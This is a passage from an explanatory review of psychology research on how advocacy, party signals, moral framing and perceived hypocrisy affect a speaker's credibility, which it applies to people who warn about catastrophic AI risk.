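| Tax rebates for solar panels | 2.43 | +0.29 (significant) |
| Limits on coastal development | 3.17 | +0.26 (significant) |
| Restrictions on medical marijuana | 3.50 | +0.17 |
| The contested climate policy | 3.82 | +0.01 |
| Compulsory flu shots | 4.10 | −0.38 (significant) |

Compulsory flu shots were the most controversial proposal and the only one that clearly reduced Wilson's credibility (d of about 0.27). Limits on coastal development were also fairly controversial, but they increased his credibility. Beall and colleagues suggest that the results differed because of who would have to comply. A flu-shot law would apply to every reader, while few readers own coastal land. This fits reactance theory. Readers' political ideology did not explain why the results differed between topics.

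Some of the lost credibility may instead come from a factual claim that readers found hard to believe. In both flu proposals, Wilson also said that the measure was "simple and inexpensive". That is plausible for signs about hand-washing, but a reader could easily dispute it for a law requiring some 300 million people to get a flu shot every year.

Neither this experiment nor the Dutch one measured whether participants believed in the danger. Readers who rated Wilson lower for wanting compulsory vaccination may have remained just as convinced that flu is dangerous. The mask experiment's question about trusting the information comes closer to measuring belief, and the recommendation made no difference to the answers.

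### Showing fear or telling a personal story

Some scientists worry that they will look biased if they show how they feel about a danger, even if they recommend nothing. Van Eck and van der Meer (2025) tested this in *Narratives of hope and concern* with 882 American adults, who each read one of six versions of a blog post by an invented climate scientist. The scientist was pessimistic ("I am extremely scared"), optimistic or neutral about the future, and he either gave statistics about heat waves or described one that closed his children's school.

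The expert's credibility averaged 5.01 out of 7 when he was pessimistic, 5.02 when he was optimistic and 4.86 when he was neutral, differences that could be due to chance. It averaged 4.97 whether he told the personal story or gave statistics. So neither showing emotion nor talking about his family lowered his credibility.

The personal story worked somewhat better with optimism (5.18) than in neutral language (4.70). Van Eck and van der Meer suggest that audiences want consistency and will accept either a detached expert or a worried citizen. It does seem odd for a man to describe his children sweating through a heat wave without expressing any feeling about it. Readers who already trusted climate scientists were also somewhat more receptive to his personal stories.

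Pessimism made the post feel more intense (an average of 4.55 out of 7, against 3.87 for the neutral version). But it did not make people see climate change as a bigger risk (4.86 against 4.76) or more willing to act (4.10 against 4.11). That is weaker than the average effect of frightening health messages, perhaps because Americans have firmer opinions about climate change than about many health risks. The result is mildly reassuring for someone who is frightened by AI, because admitting fear probably won't reduce their credibility much, though it may not persuade anyone either. Professor Wilson blamed nobody, so the experiment didn't test the effect of combining fear with an accusation.

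### Taking a political side

Scientists lose much more credibility when they signal which party they support. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) first estimated how common this is. Of about 98,000 American academics on Twitter, 44% took a side at least once between 2016 and 2022 on abortion, climate, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of a sample of ordinary American users.

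The researchers then asked 1,704 American adults to rate the credibility of five invented scientists from 0 to 10. Each profile listed the scientist's gender, field, seniority and university, then a Twitter biography and a real tweet that suggested a political position. The politically neutral scientist was rated the most credible on average. Moderate Democrats scored 7% lower and strong Democrats 11% lower, while moderate Republicans scored 9% lower and strong Republicans 39% lower. A second sample of 2,000 people gave nearly the same results. *Politicized scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2025), a later version of the research with 4,000 American respondents, reported the same pattern.

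These averages combine the reactions of each party's supporters, which were very different. The table shows how far each group's credibility ratings were from its rating of the neutral scientist.

| Scientist's apparent politics | Democratic readers | Republican readers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | About the same as neutral | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | About the same as neutral | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −18% | +3% |
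| Strong Republican | −60% | −12% |

Most of the loss in credibility came from readers on the opposite political side. Republicans also rated strongly Republican scientists as less credible, but the drop was smaller than for Democratic scientists. The 60% figure should be read with some caution because the tweets differed in subject as well as party, and readers may have objected to what the strong Republican's tweet said about a particular issue. Participants also rated five scientists in a row, which may have drawn their attention to politics.

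A follow-up task avoided the second problem by showing each participant only one economist. Some participants saw an economist who tweeted about game theory. Others saw one who tweeted about a study linking harsh policies towards migrants to poorer health and "a higher risk of death". The migration tweet, which Alabrese and colleagues published with their survey instructions, makes no recommendation and mentions no party. Even so, Republicans found the migration economist 12% less credible than the game theorist, while Democrats found them 8.6% more credible. Adding "Advocate for Equality" to the migration economist's biography lowered their credibility among Republicans by another 5%, while adding "Proud Patriot" instead raised it by about 5%.

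A scientist who reports only a risk can still lose credibility with people who dislike its political implications. Leaving out the recommendation would not have protected this economist. The reaction may be partly to the tweet's phrase "hostile environment policies", which is a common name for such policies but also sounds critical of the governments concerned.

An open endorsement of a candidate is an even stronger signal. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, later told a random selection of participants about it. Trump supporters who were told trusted *Nature* much less than those who weren't, and they also trusted scientists in general less. They were much less likely to request the journal's articles on how well COVID-19 vaccines worked when offered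 them, though they were the people it most needed to reach about vaccines. Biden supporters' trust barely changed, and there was little sign that the endorsement altered anyone's opinion of either candidate.

Several journals endorsed the Democratic candidate or opposed the Republican one before the 2020 and 2024 elections. *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journal Decrease Trust in Science* reports three preregistered experiments on these endorsements with 6,281 participants. Trust in science fell, mainly among moderates and conservatives. Participants also thought science was less impartial and less relevant to their daily lives, and they trusted specific scientific recommendations less. The losses among moderates show that an endorsement can put off people outside the opposing camp.

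### Why a recommendation costs less than a party label

Advocacy does appear to make scientists look less objective, as some fear. In a 2021 study in the United States and Germany, which van Sebille and colleagues summarize, people saw a scientist who advocated climate policies as less objective but no less honest or trustworthy, and they thought the scientist was acting more in society's interest. A speaker can therefore lose a little credibility in one respect and gain some in another. About 70% of people in both countries said that climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies.

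Beall and colleagues' results suggest which motives matter. Wilson's readers were more likely to think he wanted to persuade them when he made a proposal, on all four topics, and this did not reduce his credibility on any of them. They marked him down when they thought he wanted personal promotion. What helped most consistently was the impression that he wanted to serve the public or was following the evidence. The compulsory flu-shot proposal lowered ratings of his desire to serve the public by 0.37 points, and each of those points went with 0.41 points of credibility:

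−0.37 × 0.41 = −0.15

That is about two-fifths of the total loss of 0.38. As with the vaccine tweet, the researchers didn't randomize the middle step, so the true share could be smaller.

If motive matters this much, a mild recommendation may help because it shows concern for the people at risk. A doctor who described a danger but refused to say what to do about it would seem unhelpful. A party label suggests instead that the scientist may want one side to win and may choose facts accordingly. Many Americans already suspect climate scientists of similar motives. In a 2016 Pew survey cited in *There is not one public*, only 23% thought concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time.

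Audience expectations probably matter too. Beall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, in which some people learned that climate scientists mostly aim to inform and others that they mostly aim to persuade. A persuasive message raised trust among those who expected persuasion and lowered it among those who expected information. This suggests that scientists who want to persuade can lose less trust by saying so. But *Values in environmental research* found that scientists who publicly acknowledged their values could lose some credibility, depending partly on whether the audience shared those values.

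A call to slow down AI is more controversial than garden tiles. For most of the public it resembles a limit on coastal development, while for AI engineers it is closer to the compulsory flu shot. Experts who make the call would probably lose more credibility with everyone if the proposal became associated with one political party. These are inferences from other subjects, since none of these scientists was talking about AI.

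The experiments also leave the second of the climate scientists' fears largely untested, because members of the public did most of the rating. Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists, who generally thought it acceptable to express political opinions about their own field but inappropriate about other subjects. On average, they guessed that expressing political opinions on social media reduces the public's trust in a scientist by about 30%, but the measured reduction was 16.6%. The survey did not measure how much less the scientists themselves would believe the research of a colleague who expressed such opinions.

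## Do moral arguments win people over or harden them?

Speakers who call for action on a risk often add a moral argument, such as "it is wrong to expose people to this danger without their consent". Such arguments can persuade people, but they may also turn opinions about what is likely or useful into opinions about right and wrong, which are harder to change when new evidence arrives.

### How psychologists measure moral conviction

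Two people might support a smoking ban in restaurants, one because he dislikes the smell and the other because she thinks it is wrong to make waiters breathe smoke. If the ban cost restaurants money, he might drop his support, while she would probably keep hers. Psychologists would say she holds her view with *moral conviction*. According to the research reviewed in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), people experience such a view as objectively right, expect it to apply to everybody, and consider it especially important.

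Researchers usually measure moral conviction by asking people about it. In the vaping experiment, Arhiri and colleagues asked participants how far their position on vaping reflected their core moral beliefs, how closely their feelings about it were tied to right and wrong, and whether they saw vaping as a moral issue. A person who thinks vaping rescues smokers can score as high on these questions as one who thinks it corrupts teenagers. Other researchers ask people whether they would change their minds if the consequences turned out differently.

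Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt stress in *Attitude Moralization* that people can hold the same attitude with different degrees of moral conviction. People who disagree with a group usually move somewhat closer to its opinion, but Luttrell and Togans (2021) cite several studies in which people moved less if they saw their own opinion as a moral one. They also cite studies in which such people changed less in response to persuasive arguments. Much of this evidence is correlational, and people who moralize an issue may also know and care more about it, which would make them harder to sway anyway.

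### Arguing from the audience's values

If people resist arguments that ignore their values, a speaker might do better to argue from those values. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who did much to develop this approach, call it *moral reframing*. The speaker presents a position in terms of the audience's own moral concerns, even if the speaker holds it for other reasons.

The approach draws on moral foundations theory, which Huang, Yang and Chu (2022) summarize in *Framing Climate Change Impacts as Moral Violations*. The theory proposes that people judge right and wrong by five basic concerns: care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. American liberals give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five about equally and so care more than liberals do about loyalty, authority and purity. Newspapers and public service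 announcements mostly discuss climate change in terms of care and fairness, for example by mentioning the debt rich countries owe poor ones.

In 2013, Feinberg and Willer gave people an environmental message about contamination, pollution and the need to purify nature. Conservatives who read it became as favourable to environmental protection as liberals were. Wolsko and colleagues later compared a message about loyalty, authority and purity with one about care and fairness. Right-leaning readers expressed more pro-environmental beliefs after the first message, while left-leaning readers responded equally to both. Messages of this kind can also be bossy. Huang and colleagues quote one that ends with "SHOW YOUR PATRIOTISM!", which reactance theory predicts would annoy some of the people it was meant to appeal to.

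Several other teams have found that reframed messages increase support for a position, such as opposing a political candidate, but at least four have reported results that fit the idea poorly. In one set of experiments, moral arguments mainly strengthened opinions people already held, such as conservatives' support for free markets, and only one experiment gave partial support to the idea that they win over opponents. Huang and colleagues also describe mixed results from studies that presented climate action to conservatives as "stewardship over the earth" or as a matter of national security. Reframing depends on moral differences between liberals and conservatives, which may be smaller than assumed. In later research cited by Huang and colleagues, both groups relied on the same three concerns (care, fairness and purity) when they judged influential people.

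The best general estimate of how much such matching helps comes from *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. The experiments matched messages to people's goals, needs or values. For example, a charity might tell people who want to make friends that volunteers meet a lot of people, and tell altruistic people how much volunteers help society. Moral framing was one of several kinds of matching included. On average, matching increased persuasion by an r of 0.20, or a d of about 0.41. If half of all readers accept the message they read, that means 600 out of every 1,000 accept a matched message and 400 out of 1,000 accept an unmatched one. This is about twice the effect of the typical choice in writing a message, and several times the estimated loss in persuasion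 from phrasing a message as a command.

A campaigner should expect a benefit smaller than 0.20. The effects varied a lot between studies, and some researchers have found that matching made a message less persuasive. The benefit was largest when the comparison message conflicted with people's motives, so part of the 0.20 probably reflects the harm that a badly matched message does. It was also larger when researchers created the relevant motive in the laboratory than when they measured existing ones, and most speakers have to work with the motives their audience already has. In a newer experiment on political persuasion, a simple, generally persuasive argument did about as well as a tailored one, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026).

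### Which moral messages do people believe?

Most research on moral reframing asks whether people support a policy. Huang and colleagues also asked whether people believed the message, which is more relevant to warnings. They wrote seven short messages that presented the effects of climate change as violations of a moral value. Four appealed to care or fairness and concerned human health, animal health, global inequality and species loss. The other three appealed to loyalty (national security), authority (God's creation) and purity (water contamination). Each participant read one message with a photograph and rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was, from 1 to 7.

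Huang and colleagues ran the experiment with 169 American students and then with 206 people recruited online. The care and fairness messages scored higher for credibility in both samples, by about 1.0 point among the students and 0.7 online. The researchers suggest that claims about health and inequality sound more scientific than claims about God's creation. People who found their message more credible also supported climate policies more strongly. Among the students, each extra point of credibility went with 0.30 points more support, which gives an effect of the care and fairness messages through credibility of:

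1.0 × 0.30 = 0.30

Huang and colleagues conclude from this that credibility helps explain why some moral messages do better than others, but the care and fairness messages did not do better. The correlation between the type of message and policy support was −0.06 among the students and −0.01 online, both practically zero. As with the vaccine tweet, people's existing opinions may explain why credibility and support went together.

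The gap in credibility between the two types of message was wider among liberals. Among the students, the effect through credibility was 0.41 for those well to the liberal side of the average and 0.18 for those well to the other side. Huang and colleagues conclude that credibility mattered less for conservatives, but the evidence is weak. The corresponding difference in the online sample was not statistically significant, and the less liberal students were moderates, close to the midpoint of the political scale. There was also no control group that read about climate change without a moral frame, so the experiments can't show whether moral language makes a warning more or less believable than a plain one.

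### Who responds to moral arguments

Whether a moral argument persuades people seems to depend on how much they already see the issue as a moral one. Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty tested this in *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (2019) by giving people arguments against their own opinions, some explicitly moral and some not. The moral arguments were more persuasive among people whose opinions already had a strong moral basis, while the non-moral arguments did better among people whose opinions had less of a moral basis. Luttrell reports the same pattern for opinions about recycling.

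This can be consistent with the evidence that moralized attitudes resist persuasion if people with moral convictions are hard to persuade in general, and hardest to persuade with arguments that leave morality out. Someone who recycles as a moral duty may not care that recycling costs the council money, but she might listen to the argument that it sends waste to poor countries. A neighbour who recycles out of habit may care more about the cost.

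If the pattern extends to AI, a moral argument such as "it is wrong to gamble with people's lives" should work best on people who already see AI as a moral issue. A technical argument should be more persuasive to an engineer who sees loss of control as a technical question. Nobody in these experiments read about AI risk, so this is only a prediction.

People with moral convictions may also listen more when a speaker acknowledges their side. The British Psychological Society's *People on opposite sides* describes experiments by Mengran Xu and Richard Petty, who began by showing 375 Americans messages about gun control or freedom of speech for Nazis. People who held their opinion on moral grounds became more open to the opposing position when the message also recognized arguments for their own.

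### How a moral argument can persuade and harden at once

The most direct evidence that moral arguments harden people comes from experiments about technology. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults, about police surveillance technologies and hiring algorithms. Participants read a moral message against the technology, a non-moral message against it, or a control message. A moral objection to hiring algorithms might be that they treat applicants unjustly, and a non-moral one that they cost more than they save.

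Both moral and non-moral messages turned people against the technologies. The moral messages also made people less willing to compromise and led them to see their opinion as more of a moral matter, while the non-moral messages led them to see it as less of one. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had raised the possibility that a technique meant to bridge moral divides could widen them, and they recommend caution in using it.

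Moral arguments may harden opinion partly because they provoke anger. *How Emotional Frames Moralize and Polarize Political Attitudes* (2018) argues, from three experiments on emerging food debates, that arguments which provoke anger and disgust are especially likely to turn an issue into a moral one and push opinions apart. If so, an accusation likely to anger people, such as "the companies are gambling with our lives," should harden opinion more than a calm argument about consent, though the experiments did not compare those two kinds of wording.

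Some campaigners may want hardened supporters. *Moral Gridlock?*, an Association for Psychological Science article about the technology experiments, makes this point and adds that uncompromising conviction can also stop legislators from acting. People with moral convictions take part in politics more and are less likely to give way to a majority. The essay *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* relies on a similar idea when it argues that a non-violent movement could delay artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) if it won enough support from the public, politicians or investors. Such a movement needs people who will still care in ten years, whereas negotiating a partial limit with AI companies requires supporters who will accept less than they asked for.

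### When later evidence may point the other way

Hardened opinions do the most harm when the science is unsettled. In the vaping experiment described earlier, people who had read the poster "Vaping kills!" had less trust in an invented study that found health benefits. In the other half of the experiment, the invented study found that smokers who switched to vaping had the same risk of cancer and heart disease as those who kept smoking. Trust in this study, on a scale from 13 to 78, averaged 53.2 among people who had read "Vaping kills!", 40.6 among those who had read the Latin text, and 34.5 among those who had read "Vaping saves lives!"

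So a slogan in favour of a product made people less receptive to later bad news about it. Similarly, people who come to believe that building AI is a moral duty because it will cure diseases may be quicker to dismiss evidence that it is dangerous.

The direction of these results is plausible, but their size is hard to believe. The difference between the two slogans amounts to a d of about 2 for the unfavourable study and 1.6 for the favourable one, when most choices about a message produce something nearer 0.2. There are also problems with the checks that Arhiri and colleagues made:

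- Participants rated whether the study they had read found a negative or positive effect on health, from −2 to +2. Those who read about benefits averaged −0.10 and those who read the unfavourable study averaged 0.20, which is the wrong way round. Even if the scale was accidentally reversed, the gap is tiny for studies with opposite conclusions.
- The scale for moral conviction had three questions with answers from 1 to 5, so nobody could score above 15. The reported averages after the two slogans were 15.7 and 16.6.

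Research on COVID-19 gives some independent support. Arhiri and colleagues describe an experiment in which Graso and collaborators asked people to rate two research proposals with the same methods, one on whether to continue efforts to eliminate the virus and the other on whether to abandon them. People's ratings of scientific quality seemed to depend on their moral views about elimination.

Arhiri and colleagues also cite evidence that making a behaviour seem more immoral can lead people to judge it riskier, even when the science gives them no reason to. A moralizing message might therefore increase belief in a warning whether or not the warning is true, and a researcher who measured belief straight afterwards would count the message as a success either way.

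People who take health advice as a moral rule have more reason to resist changes to it. This hardly matters for smoking, since nobody expects a future study to show that cigarettes are safe. But researchers are still studying the long-term effects of vaping, and during the pandemic officials had to change their advice as results came in. Moral views can also rule out compromises, such as Arhiri and colleagues' example of making e-cigarettes available only on prescription, to smokers who want to quit. People who think vaping is wrong will oppose that, and so will people who think it is wrong to restrict something that saves lives.

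The evidence on catastrophic AI risk is more like the evidence on vaping than the evidence on smoking, because experts disagree widely about the danger and new research could raise or lower their estimates. Someone who has accepted the warning as a moral cause might distrust a study showing that a safety method works, for the same reason that readers of "Vaping kills!" distrusted good news about vaping.

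### Moral opposition to AI

Many people already see AI as a moral issue, though mostly because of its everyday uses. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues describe four studies of this in their preprint *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They first analysed 69,890 headlines from American news media between 2018 and 2024. AI headlines used moral language about as much as headlines on genetically modified organisms and vaccines, and the use of moral language in AI headlines surged after the image generator DALL-E and ChatGPT launched.

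Headlines show how journalists write, so the team also surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, companionship and legal work. Between 6% and 44% opposed each use. Most opponents gave answers typical of moral conviction. They said they would object even if AI proved beneficial, and that the use was wrong everywhere, regardless of how much it occurred. In an earlier version of the preprint, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses covered.

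These people are a minority of the public. If "most opponents" means just over half, they make up about 3% of Americans for the use with the least opposition and 22% for the use with the most.

People who opposed one use of AI also tended to oppose the others. In the statistical analysis, a single general attitude to AI explained people's answers better than a separate opinion about each use did. This can be true even though people's moral judgements varied widely across 100 uses of AI in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), just as pupils who do well in maths tend to do well in French even if the French exam is much harder.

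In the last study, the team invited earlier participants back 75 or 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralization in the earlier survey. This does not show that moral conviction caused the difference, because people who object to AI may also have less practice with it.

Opponents mostly gave practical reasons for their views. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues interpret this as a sign that moral intuition comes first and people find the reasons afterwards. If they are right, answering each practical objection with facts will achieve little. Skitka and colleagues doubt that attitudes generally become moral through intuition. A person can also have both practical and moral objections to the same thing. One of the preprint's co-authors, Michael Inzlicht, has a clear opinion on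 AI himself. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), he calls it "normal technology" despite "all the hype and doom".

The results provide little evidence about warnings of catastrophe. People may think AI-generated art is wrong without having an opinion about whether AI could escape human control, and may use AI every day while expecting a catastrophe.

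### Can a moral stance on AI be reasonable?

Many ordinary moral rules hold whatever the consequences, so an opinion that does the same isn't necessarily irrational. Most people would object to secretly testing drugs on prisoners even if the tests saved lives, and a survey like the one on AI would record them as insensitive to consequences. Philosophers call such views *deontological*, meaning that they judge an act by rules or duties instead of only by its results. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that a deontological objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people moralize.

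The answer probably depends on the objection. An illustrator might object that companies trained image generators on her work without permission. Better images would not resolve that objection, so she can reasonably keep her view as the technology improves. Someone who objects that AI uses too much water is making a factual claim, which evidence ought to affect. If he learns that his figure for water use is wrong and immediately switches to a different objection, the intuition-first explanation fits him better.

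The argument about consent to catastrophic risk combines a moral judgment with a factual claim. If AI companies took a serious risk with other people's lives and nothing went wrong, they would still have done something wrong, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has. So a person can reasonably refuse to let AI's benefits settle the matter. But the argument assumes that the risk is serious, which is a factual question. A person who holds it reasonably would drop or at least soften it if good evidence showed that the danger was negligible.

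## Does it matter whether the speaker lives by the warning?

When someone argues that a behaviour is wrong, listeners often judge the speaker by the same standard. Shahzeen Attari, who studies how people think about energy use, recalls in Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* that an audience member at one of her seminars asked why they should listen to someone who had flown to the meeting. Attari thought the question irrelevant, since her flight could not make her findings false, but she and her colleagues have found that audiences care a great deal about a speaker's own behaviour.

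*Perceived hypocrisy* is an audience's belief that a speaker breaks the standard he or she urges on others. It might make people trust the speaker less or ignore the advice. It might also make them doubt the danger itself, but researchers have studied this effect much less.

### Why people dislike hypocrites

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand proposed that people dislike hypocrites because they feel deceived, rather than because hypocrites are inconsistent or lack the willpower to follow their own rules. When someone condemns a behaviour, listeners assume that he avoids it himself, so a hypocrite gains a good reputation he doesn't deserve. Jordan and colleagues call this *false signalling*.

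The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies that tested this idea. In the first, 619 people read four stories about misconduct, such as a student cheating on a take-home chemistry exam. In some versions, a character condemned the misconduct in conversation. Participants thought better of that character, but only if the story didn't reveal how the character behaved. In the second study, condemning a behaviour improved a character's reputation more than saying outright that he or she didn't do it.

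The third study compared hypocrites with liars. Participants thought slightly less of a character who downloaded music illegally after condemning the practice than of one who did so after denying that she did it (d of about 0.26). This may be because condemning a behaviour implies innocence more convincingly than a denial does, even though it is only an opinion and the denial is a lie.

The fourth study included "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it too. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing without criticizing anyone. In the last study, hypocrites admitted to an unrelated but equally serious misdeed, and this did not help them. So the confession seems to work by correcting a false impression rather than by showing general humility.

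If Jordan and colleagues are right, a moralizing tone makes a speaker more vulnerable to charges of hypocrisy. A person who says "this may cause a catastrophe" has implied little about his own conduct. If he adds "and anyone with a conscience would refuse to take part", he implies that he refuses, and he will look worse if people learn that he doesn't. But the characters in these studies were commenting on things like cheating and illegal downloads, not warning about a danger, so the studies can't show whether people stop believing a hypocrite's factual claims.

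Admitting a lapse may also be safer than relaxing the rule. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies, with 3,545 participants, of reactions to people who took a position on lying. Those who said lying is sometimes acceptable, and behaved accordingly, faced greater social penalties than hypocrites who condemned all lying. An honest hypocrite still upholds the rule that these speakers had loosened. By analogy, "I fly too much, and I shouldn't" might be better received than "flying is fine if you have a good reason", even if the second speaker is more consistent. But people may hold stricter views about lying than about flying.

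Other psychologists think false signalling is too narrow an explanation. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* proposes that people see hypocrisy whenever someone enjoys a moral benefit he hasn't earned, such as feeling more virtuous than his behaviour justifies. On this view a man could be a hypocrite without misleading anyone, for example if he made a private donation to ease his conscience about a dishonest deal. The two theories mostly make the same predictions about public warnings, because a speaker caught breaking his own rule has usually both misled people and enjoyed undeserved credit.

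### Climate researchers with large carbon footprints

Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested how people respond when they learn that a climate researcher uses a lot of energy. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016) describes their first experiments, two online surveys of about 3,000 Americans. Participants imagined a talk in which a leading climate researcher advised people to fly less and use less energy at home, and then learned about the researcher's own habits. In one version, an audience member asked whether he had flown across the country to give the talk, and he replied that he regularly flew to lectures all over the world for his job.

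Participants answered several questions about the researcher's credibility, and Attari and colleagues combined the answers into a scale from −1 to +1. His credibility averaged 0.55 when he told the questioner that he used little energy at home and 0.00 when he said he used a lot. Participants minded high energy use at home more than flying, although flying usually makes up more of a researcher's carbon footprint. They may have excused the flights as part of the job. Buying carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, partly repaired his reputation.

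People who found the researcher more credible were much more likely to plan to take his advice. Nearly 90% of those who found him most credible intended to save energy at home, compared with fewer than 30% of those who found him least credible. That gap is much larger than the effect of his own energy use, probably because people who already wanted to save energy were more inclined to trust him.

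The follow-up makes it possible to estimate the effect more realistically. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) gave 3,646 Americans a similar story, in which the researcher had either a modest home with a low energy bill or a large home with a high one. His credibility averaged 0.51 with the low bill and 0.07 with the high one. Their statistical model predicts that 32% of people intend to save energy at home when credibility is −1, and 92% when it is +1. Reading off the curve between those points gives:

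- credibility of 0.07 (high bill): about 72% intend to save energy
- credibility of 0.51 (low bill): about 84% intend to save energy

So the researcher would lose roughly 12 people in every 100 because of his high bill. That would be a large effect for a single detail about a speaker, but much smaller than the 60-point gap between the extremes. The estimate of 12 may be too high, for the same reason as before.

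### Support for policies, and researchers who reform

The 2019 experiment mainly tested whether the researcher's habits also affect support for laws. Besides giving advice on saving energy, he recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Participants rated their support from 1 to 5. When the researcher had a high energy bill, support was about 0.2 points lower for five of the policies. For renewable energy, which was already popular, the difference was only 0.07 points and could be due to chance.

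These shifts are small compared with the fall in credibility. The merits of a carbon tax don't depend on who recommends it, and many participants would already have had an opinion about it. Still, how the researcher lived at home affected participants' views on most of the policies, though it should have made no difference.

Attari and colleagues also tested whether a researcher can win back lost credibility. They had 1,772 Americans read about a researcher who had flown a great deal or used a lot of energy at home. Some read that he had not changed, and others that he had partly reformed, for example by installing efficient light bulbs and adjusting his thermostat. A third group read that he had reformed completely, by giving up flying or by moving to a smaller home with solar panels.

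Both kinds of reform restored his credibility to about the level of a researcher who had always used little energy. The partly reformed researcher had apparently kept his large house, so people did not demand perfection. This fits the false-signalling account, because a reformed speaker's advice no longer gives a false impression of how he lives. Although the comparison between reform and no reform was randomized, the figures for the researcher who had always used little energy came from the 2016 surveys, so the comparison with him was not randomized and is weaker.

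The participants in both 2019 experiments came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for money. In the larger experiment, about 40% called themselves liberal or extremely liberal, and 14% called themselves conservative or extremely conservative. Participants in both answered minutes after reading the story, and Attari and colleagues don't know how long the loss of credibility lasts.

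### Do people hold experts to a higher standard?

In *Credibility, communication, and climate change* (2020), Sparkman and Attari had each participant read about Katherine Branner, who was either a leading scientist giving a public talk or a neighbour the participant met on the way home. She recommended a renewable electricity package that cost about 10% more than the standard one. The researchers recruited 2,362 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 2,204, after removing those who seemed to be answering from abroad.

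Branner also described how she lived, in one of three versions:

- **Unsustainable:** her home was among the least efficient 5%, she ate a lot of meat, and she hadn't yet signed up for the package.
- **Somewhat sustainable:** her home was in the more efficient half, she had cut down on meat and flying, and she had signed up.
- **Highly sustainable:** her home was among the most efficient 1%, she ate no meat or cheese and never flew, and she had signed up.

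The table gives her average credibility, from −1 to +1, and how likely participants were to look into the package, from 1 to 5.

| Lifestyle | Credibility as expert | Credibility as neighbour | Interest, expert | Interest, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Highly sustainable | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

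Branner's unsustainable lifestyle reduced interest in the package by about half a point when she was an expert, and by less than 0.2 points when she was a neighbour. Sparkman and Attari suggest that people expect more consistency from experts. In experiments on moral outrage, Dong et al. (2021) similarly found that people were angrier at hypocrites who seemed competent, even if their competence had nothing to do with the hypocrisy.

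The highly sustainable Branner was no more credible than the somewhat sustainable one. Interest in the package was about 0.1 points lower, which could easily be chance (p = 0.09). The results support the claim that extreme virtue doesn't help an advocate, but they are weak evidence that it hurts.

The design leaves some doubt about what people were reacting to. The unsustainable Branner had not bought the thing she was recommending, while the other two had. Participants may have cared about that and paid little attention to her diet or her flights. If so, speakers need to follow the specific advice they give, and the rest of their behavior matters less.

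### When good behaviour annoys people

Sparkman and Attari included the highly sustainable version because some people resent and disparage those whose good behaviour seems like a reproach to their own. Psychologists call this *do-gooder derogation*. Minson and Monin studied it in meat-eaters' opinions of vegetarians (*Do-Gooder Derogation*, 2011).

First, 47 students who ate meat wrote down three words that came to mind when they thought of vegetarians. Nearly half (47%) wrote at least one negative word, such as "preachy", "self-righteous" or "annoying". The students also rated the morality of vegetarians and non-vegetarians from −3 to +3, and guessed how vegetarians would answer. They rated vegetarians 0.32 points higher than non-vegetarians, but expected vegetarians to put the gap at 2.89 points. The wider the gap a student expected, the more negative the student's words were (r = −0.52).

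That correlation might only mean that people who dislike vegetarians also imagine that vegetarians are smug. So Minson and Monin ran an experiment with 255 students. Half thought about how vegetarians would judge them and then rated vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence. The other half did the ratings first. Students who thought about being judged first gave slightly more negative ratings (3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale, d of about 0.3).

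No vegetarian spoke in either study, so the students imagined the criticism themselves. They also expected harsher judgment than vegetarians actually gave. In a follow-up survey, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate meat-eaters' morality at −1.14, but the vegetarians' average rating was −0.33. A speaker who avoids blaming anybody may therefore still sound moralizing to people who expect to be judged.

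The effect is easy to overstate, since 53% of the students in the first study wrote only neutral or positive words, as Guidetti, Graziani and Cavazza (2022) point out. Later research has still found the same link between seeming moralistic and being less popular. PsyPost's *Moralistic impressions help explain the reduced social attractiveness of vegetarians and vegans* describes an experiment in which 412 British meat-eaters were most willing to associate with other meat-eaters.

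People seem to resent a principled person most when they have already done what that person refuses to do. Minson and Monin describe an earlier experiment by Monin and colleagues about a man asked to pick a burglar from a line-up in which the obvious suspect was the only Black man. He refused and called the task offensive. People who only read about him preferred him to someone who had accused the Black suspect, but people who had first done the task and accused the suspect themselves disliked him. Colleagues who stay at an AI company might similarly resent a researcher who resigns on principle.

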